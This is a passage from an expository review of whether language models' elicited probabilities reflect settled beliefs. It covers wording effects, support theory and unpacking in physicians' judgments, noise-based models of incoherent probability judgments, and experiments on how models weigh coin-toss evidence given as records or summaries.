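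Some experimenters try to prevent such mistakes with an instruction. A forecasting prompt in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) includes a warning that news coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. This is too strong as a general rule, because journalists may write more about events they consider likely. The prompt also states that most questions of this kind resolve "no", which gives the model a base rate. If the model's forecasts fall, the experimenter has to test each sentence in a separate prompt to tell whether the model gave less weight to the news or simply used the base rate.

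## Whether wording effects show that a model has no settled belief

If a model gives a patient a probability of 0.60 under one wording and 0.45 under an equivalent one, it is tempting to conclude that the model never had a settled opinion about the patient. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A degree of belief is about a state of affairs, such as a patient being urgent, and not about a sentence.
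2. A degree of belief therefore stays the same under any rewording that its holder recognizes as equivalent.
3. A language model's probabilities change under such rewordings.
4. So a language model's probabilities do not express degrees of belief.

### Weak points in the argument

The word "recognizes" is essential. In the clinic where 20% of patients are urgent, a doctor who doesn't know that "pyrexia" means fever might give 0.60 to a patient with a high fever and only 0.20 to a patient with high pyrexia. She has an opinion about her patients, but her answers differ because she doesn't know the word.

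The argument also treats a degree of belief as an exact number. A doctor may believe only that a probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If she has to give a single number, the wording of the question could affect which one she picks without changing her belief. A shift from 0.55 to 0.65 would then be consistent with her belief, but a shift from 0.60 to 0.15 would not. A wide enough range can excuse any inconsistency, so the range has to be fixed in advance, like an equivalence margin.

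The existing experiments don't fully support the claim that wording effects show a language model has no settled belief. Priest found that paraphrasing a complaint moved Jev's probabilities well beyond the noise floor. But Jev scored each version separately, and nobody checked whether it would classify two versions as equivalent. An experimenter could ask a model which pairs of prompts carry the same information, then measure the shifts for the pairs it classifies as equivalent. Large shifts in those pairs would be much stronger evidence for the claim than the existing results.

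Even if every premise is true, the conclusion applies only to the reported probabilities. A person can have a firm opinion and be bad at turning it into a number. Rewording the request for a probability might affect only that conversion, so the variation that Xia and colleagues found between questions about confidence is weak evidence against a settled belief. Priest's result is more relevant because rewording the case can change the opinion itself.

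When a model's probability shifts by more than the noise floor, there are several possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model has no settled probability for the case | Its answers to different questions about the case do not fit together |
| It does not recognize that the wordings are equivalent | The shift shrinks if the model works out the equivalence before answering |
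| It has a settled probability but reports it inaccurately | One hidden value predicts its answers to many different questions |
| Its probabilities belong to descriptions, not states of affairs | The shifts follow regular patterns, such as higher probabilities for more detailed descriptions |

### Inferring one value from many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden value per case can predict a model's answers to many prompts. They used 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be werewolves in a party game with secret roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

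Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked the model to choose from a list of likelihoods, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of these decisions presented four choices in three different ways. For example, the model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or offered a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Anyone who maximizes the expected result should give the same answer to all three.

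Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model has a degree of belief z for each case, and that for each decision

log odds of answering "yes" = a + b × log odds of z

Here a and b are numbers fitted to that decision, with b above zero so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They treated the printed probability as a noisy reading whose average is z. After fitting the formulas on one set of cases, they estimated z for new cases from the answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions. They also predicted the answers about probability from the decisions.

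For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Allowing two hidden values per case did not noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, the printed probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that all the other answers gave together. For example, if all the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the printed probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly.

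These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models have no settled beliefs behind their answers. Weaker models gave less consistent answers, and the framing of a decision affected them more. For example, they often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models may have the same underlying value in every framing but convert it into answers differently in each.

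Philosophers disagree about whether such a value is a belief. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. On that view, the experiment is direct evidence of belief. Others require a particular kind of internal state, which the experiment did not test for. Smolin and Wilder make only the claim about prediction, and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results yet deny that models have beliefs.

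Smolin and Wilder changed the request but never the description of the case. All 16 prompts used the same patient profile, so a model could pass their test even if its z moved every time someone paraphrased that profile. An experimenter could test for this by estimating z from 16 answers about the original profile and again from 16 answers about a paraphrase. If z stayed the same, wording would affect only the reports, but if it moved, the wording would have changed whatever lies behind them.

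Inaccurate reporting does not seem to explain all of the wording effects either. Independent errors should have no consistent direction, but Priest found that one model's paraphrases of a complaint tended to shift Jev's answers in the same direction. Potash also found contradictions that persisted across wordings in some models.

Part of a model's opinion may also form only while it reasons. In a further test, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in probabilities within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model may therefore settle on a probability within each conversation rather than hold the same one in every conversation.

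### People also respond to descriptions

If wording effects show that a model has no beliefs, the same argument should apply to people. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) is a psychological theory of why different descriptions of an event lead people to different probabilities. The theory assigns probabilities to descriptions, called hypotheses, instead of events. Each hypothesis A has an amount of support s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

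s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory's main assumption is that listing the possibilities within a hypothesis, known as unpacking, usually increases its support. Suppose "infection" has a support of 3 and "something else" has a support of 2. The probability of infection is then 3 / 5, or 0.60. If the question instead lists the alternatives as "an injury, an allergic reaction or something else", they cover the same events, but their support might rise to 3, which would lower the probability of infection to 0.50.

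With only two hypotheses, the judged probabilities add up to 1. For example, supports of 3 and 2 give probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. With more than two, the judged probabilities can add up to more than 1. Suppose a symptom has three possible causes, each with a support of 2, and people judge each cause against "any other cause". If the other two causes have a combined support of only 3 when they are unnamed, each cause gets a probability of 2/5, and the three add up to 1.2. Tversky and Koehler report that judgments follow both patterns, and that the excess is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies.

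Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found these effects in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50%. The others saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" an average total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis an average of 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

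The longer list may have reminded some doctors of diagnoses they had overlooked. That explanation is less plausible for another experiment, in which 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv judged how long a patient would live after a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four possibilities:

| Prognosis | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 14% |
| Survival to discharge, but death within a year | 26% |
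| Survival for one to ten years | 55% |
| Survival for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

No physician gave contradictory estimates, because each saw only one prognosis. But physicians received their prognoses at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a total of 164%. Most language model experiments similarly use a separate call for each question.

The physicians might have taken the question as a hint that the prognosis was likely. Redelmeier and colleagues point out that a hint should also affect questions with two possible answers. When they asked medical students for the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that their colleagues were judging other prognoses.

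*Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reports that even experienced auditors judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely when it was unpacked into four equivalent ones. However, *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) notes that later experiments by Steven Sloman and colleagues contradicted support theory by showing that listing unusual examples of a category could make it seem less likely.

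If wording effects rule out belief, then the physicians in Tel Aviv had no beliefs about how long their patient would live. Few people would accept that. One way to avoid it is to say that someone can hold different degrees of belief in different descriptions of the same event, but this rejects the argument's opening premise for people as well as models. The comparison shows that a stable response to equivalent descriptions is too strict a requirement for belief. It doesn't show that models have beliefs, since people and models could respond to wording for different reasons.

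### Coherent probabilities behind incoherent answers

It is also possible that people have coherent probabilities and report them inaccurately. Costello and Watts propose this in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012). In a simple version of their theory, people estimate a probability by recalling examples, and misread each example with probability d. If the underlying probability is p, the average answer is

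(1 − 2d) × p + d

This moves every answer towards 50%. Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3 and the probability of wind without rain is 0.2, so the probability of rain or wind is 0.5. If d is 0.1, the average answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The answers for the two parts add up to 0.60, which is more than the answer for the whole. Support theory would also predict this, but here the underlying probabilities are coherent. Answers to two complementary questions still add up to 1, because their errors cancel.

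The formula gives a total of 1 + (n − 2) × d for n possibilities that cover every outcome. The four prognoses totaled 164%, which would require a d of 0.32. Every average answer would then lie between 32% and 68%, but two of the physicians' averages were 14% and 26%. The simple version can't explain these results, though one in which d varies between questions might.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, made an early comparison between people and models. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair, the models gave separate probabilities for A, B, "A and B", "A or B" and other combinations. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, including

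P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

and

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

The models' errors followed the human pattern. Expressions with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were near zero, and the error grew with the number of extra plus terms. The formula predicts this because each answer contributes an extra d, and only a minus term can cancel the d from a plus term. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

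Zhu and Griffiths prefer a related explanation, in which the model combines a coherent probability with a prior that favours the middle of the scale. This gives the same formula for average answers but interprets d differently. They acknowledge that their results do not clearly distinguish the two theories. The results also do not prove that the model has an underlying coherent probability, because a model that always answers 50% fits the formula with d = 0.5.

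Zhu and Griffiths repeated each question five times to see how the answers varied. The answers varied most when their average was near 50%, as people's do. Both theories can explain this pattern, but it could also arise because answers close to 0% or 100% have less room to vary.

Neither theory explains why replacing a word with a synonym would change a probability. The underlying p would be the same, so the average answer should be too, unless d depends on the wording. The idea that probabilities belong to descriptions fits such shifts better. For example, Kim and Kang's models tended to give the standard form of a correct answer a higher probability than another accepted form. This difference between descriptions was systematic, but Kim and Kang did not test whether the models recognized the two forms as equivalent.

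### Stable answers without a settled belief

Stable answers across rewordings are not enough to show that a model has a settled belief, since a model that always answers 50% is also stable. Even a stable, accurate probability may not show how firmly the model holds it.

Suppose that a coin could have any bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. After k heads in n tosses, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is

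(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in 2 tosses gives a 0.50 probability of heads, and so do 32 heads in 64 tosses. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the probability rises to 0.70 in the first case but only to 0.55 in the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this distinction in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They described 64 coin tosses either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary counting each. Both descriptions give the same information about the coin, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Using six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they selected cases where a model's estimates from the record and the summary differed by at most 0.02, then added the same 16 new tosses to both.

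The estimates diverged in five of the six models. Four models changed their estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as much after a summary as after a record. The fifth, Qwen3.8 27B, changed its estimate 2.5 times as much after a record as after a summary. A rewording test that compared only the first estimates would not have detected any of these differences.

Li and colleagues also measured how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to each model. They calculated how much the final estimate depended on the share of heads in the old evidence (a) and in the new tosses (S). With m new tosses, the weight of the old evidence is

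m × a / S

For example, if the old evidence has twice as much influence as 16 new tosses, it is worth 32 tosses. For a perfect reasoner, 64 old tosses are always worth 64. In nine open models with up to 397 billion parameters, the 64 old tosses were worth 20 to 53 when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The form of the question also mattered. When a source had stated the coin's bias and the question was how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B did not revise its estimate at all. When the question was the probability of heads on the next toss, the model gave the statement only as much weight as 54 tosses, though a perfect reasoner would treat the two questions alike.

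The difference between records and summaries almost disappeared when three of the models reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated an estimate from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models treated the two forms alike once they had converted them into the same numbers, which supports the explanation that models often fail to recognize equivalence.

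However, Li and colleagues conclude that the models do not keep track of how much evidence supports an answer, but work it out again from the text each time. If so, a model can have a definite estimate without having settled how to revise it. In a separate test, they changed the internal activity of two 8-billion-parameter models so that the continuation probability of heads shifted as it would have after a different record of tosses. The estimates the models gave when asked about the coin hardly changed. The shift in continuation probability remained after a passage of irrelevant text, but 16 new tosses removed most of it, leaving at most 12% in one model and 24% in the other. When the difference came from natural records instead, 42% and 43% of it remained.

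These experiments cover only coin tosses, and some newer commercial models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon treated both records and summaries as worth close to 64 tosses, though Claude reasoned before answering, and users cannot turn that reasoning off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of a record.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared how strongly a model supports a claim with how well that support holds up when other claims are considered. A model might give the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also consider it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which would make its belief about Oslo less secure. They define a belief's stability as the share of the model's other claims, excluding those it considers false, that leave the belief's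 probability above a threshold when added as a condition.

In one study, researchers trained classifiers, known as probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity, rather than its printed probabilities, whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They applied the probes to single statements and to sentences of the form "Given x, P", using 12 open models and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. In the median model, a belief's own probability explained 39% to 47% of the variation in its stability, depending on the subject.

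Some of the unexplained variation is probably measurement error, but not all of it, because the same statements tended to be unusually stable or unstable across different models. A more serious problem is that many of the added claims have nothing to do with the belief. Information about where another city is should not affect the probability that Oslo is in Norway. A low score may therefore partly measure sensitivity to irrelevant text, which is itself an effect of wording.

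Dies and colleagues also tested whether their scores predict behaviour. They matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations. Dies and colleagues do not recommend maximizing stability, because a false belief that survives all counterevidence would get a high score.

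### Validating a number without claims about belief

An insurer can use a formula to predict accidents without asking whether the formula believes its predictions. On what could be called the measurement view, elicited probabilities should be treated the same way. The experimenter specifies a model, a type of prompt and a use, then checks whether the probabilities are accurate, stable and responsive enough for that use. The result is a claim about an observable quantity, and wording effects are one source of error.

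This view makes Dixon's calibration easier to understand. GPT-4.1-mini's raw probability of 2.6% for a clearly favourable market would be absurd as a statement of belief, but it was still a useful input to his formula. Reordering the prompt was a problem even if the model's beliefs stayed the same, because Dixon had validated the formula for only one order.

The measurement view makes no prediction about belief, so none of these experiments could refute it on that point. It does predict that validation for one use may not carry over to another, and Li and colleagues' results support this. For example, a hospital could check that a model's first estimate is accurate whether it receives a patient's full record or a summary. If staff then added new test results each day, the estimates based on the record and the summary could diverge, and the original check would not have revealed this.

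The disadvantage is that each new type of prompt needs its own validation. If a model's answers reflect a single value, an experimenter can predict its answers to untested prompts. Smolin and Wilder tried this by fitting their formulas on two fields and two ways of framing a decision, then predicting decisions in the remaining field and framing. The predictions were highly accurate for the most capable models but much less so for weaker ones. Some questions also require a concept of belief. Deceiving someone means knowingly misleading them, so judging whether a model deceived a user requires evidence about what the model believed, which an error rate does not provide.
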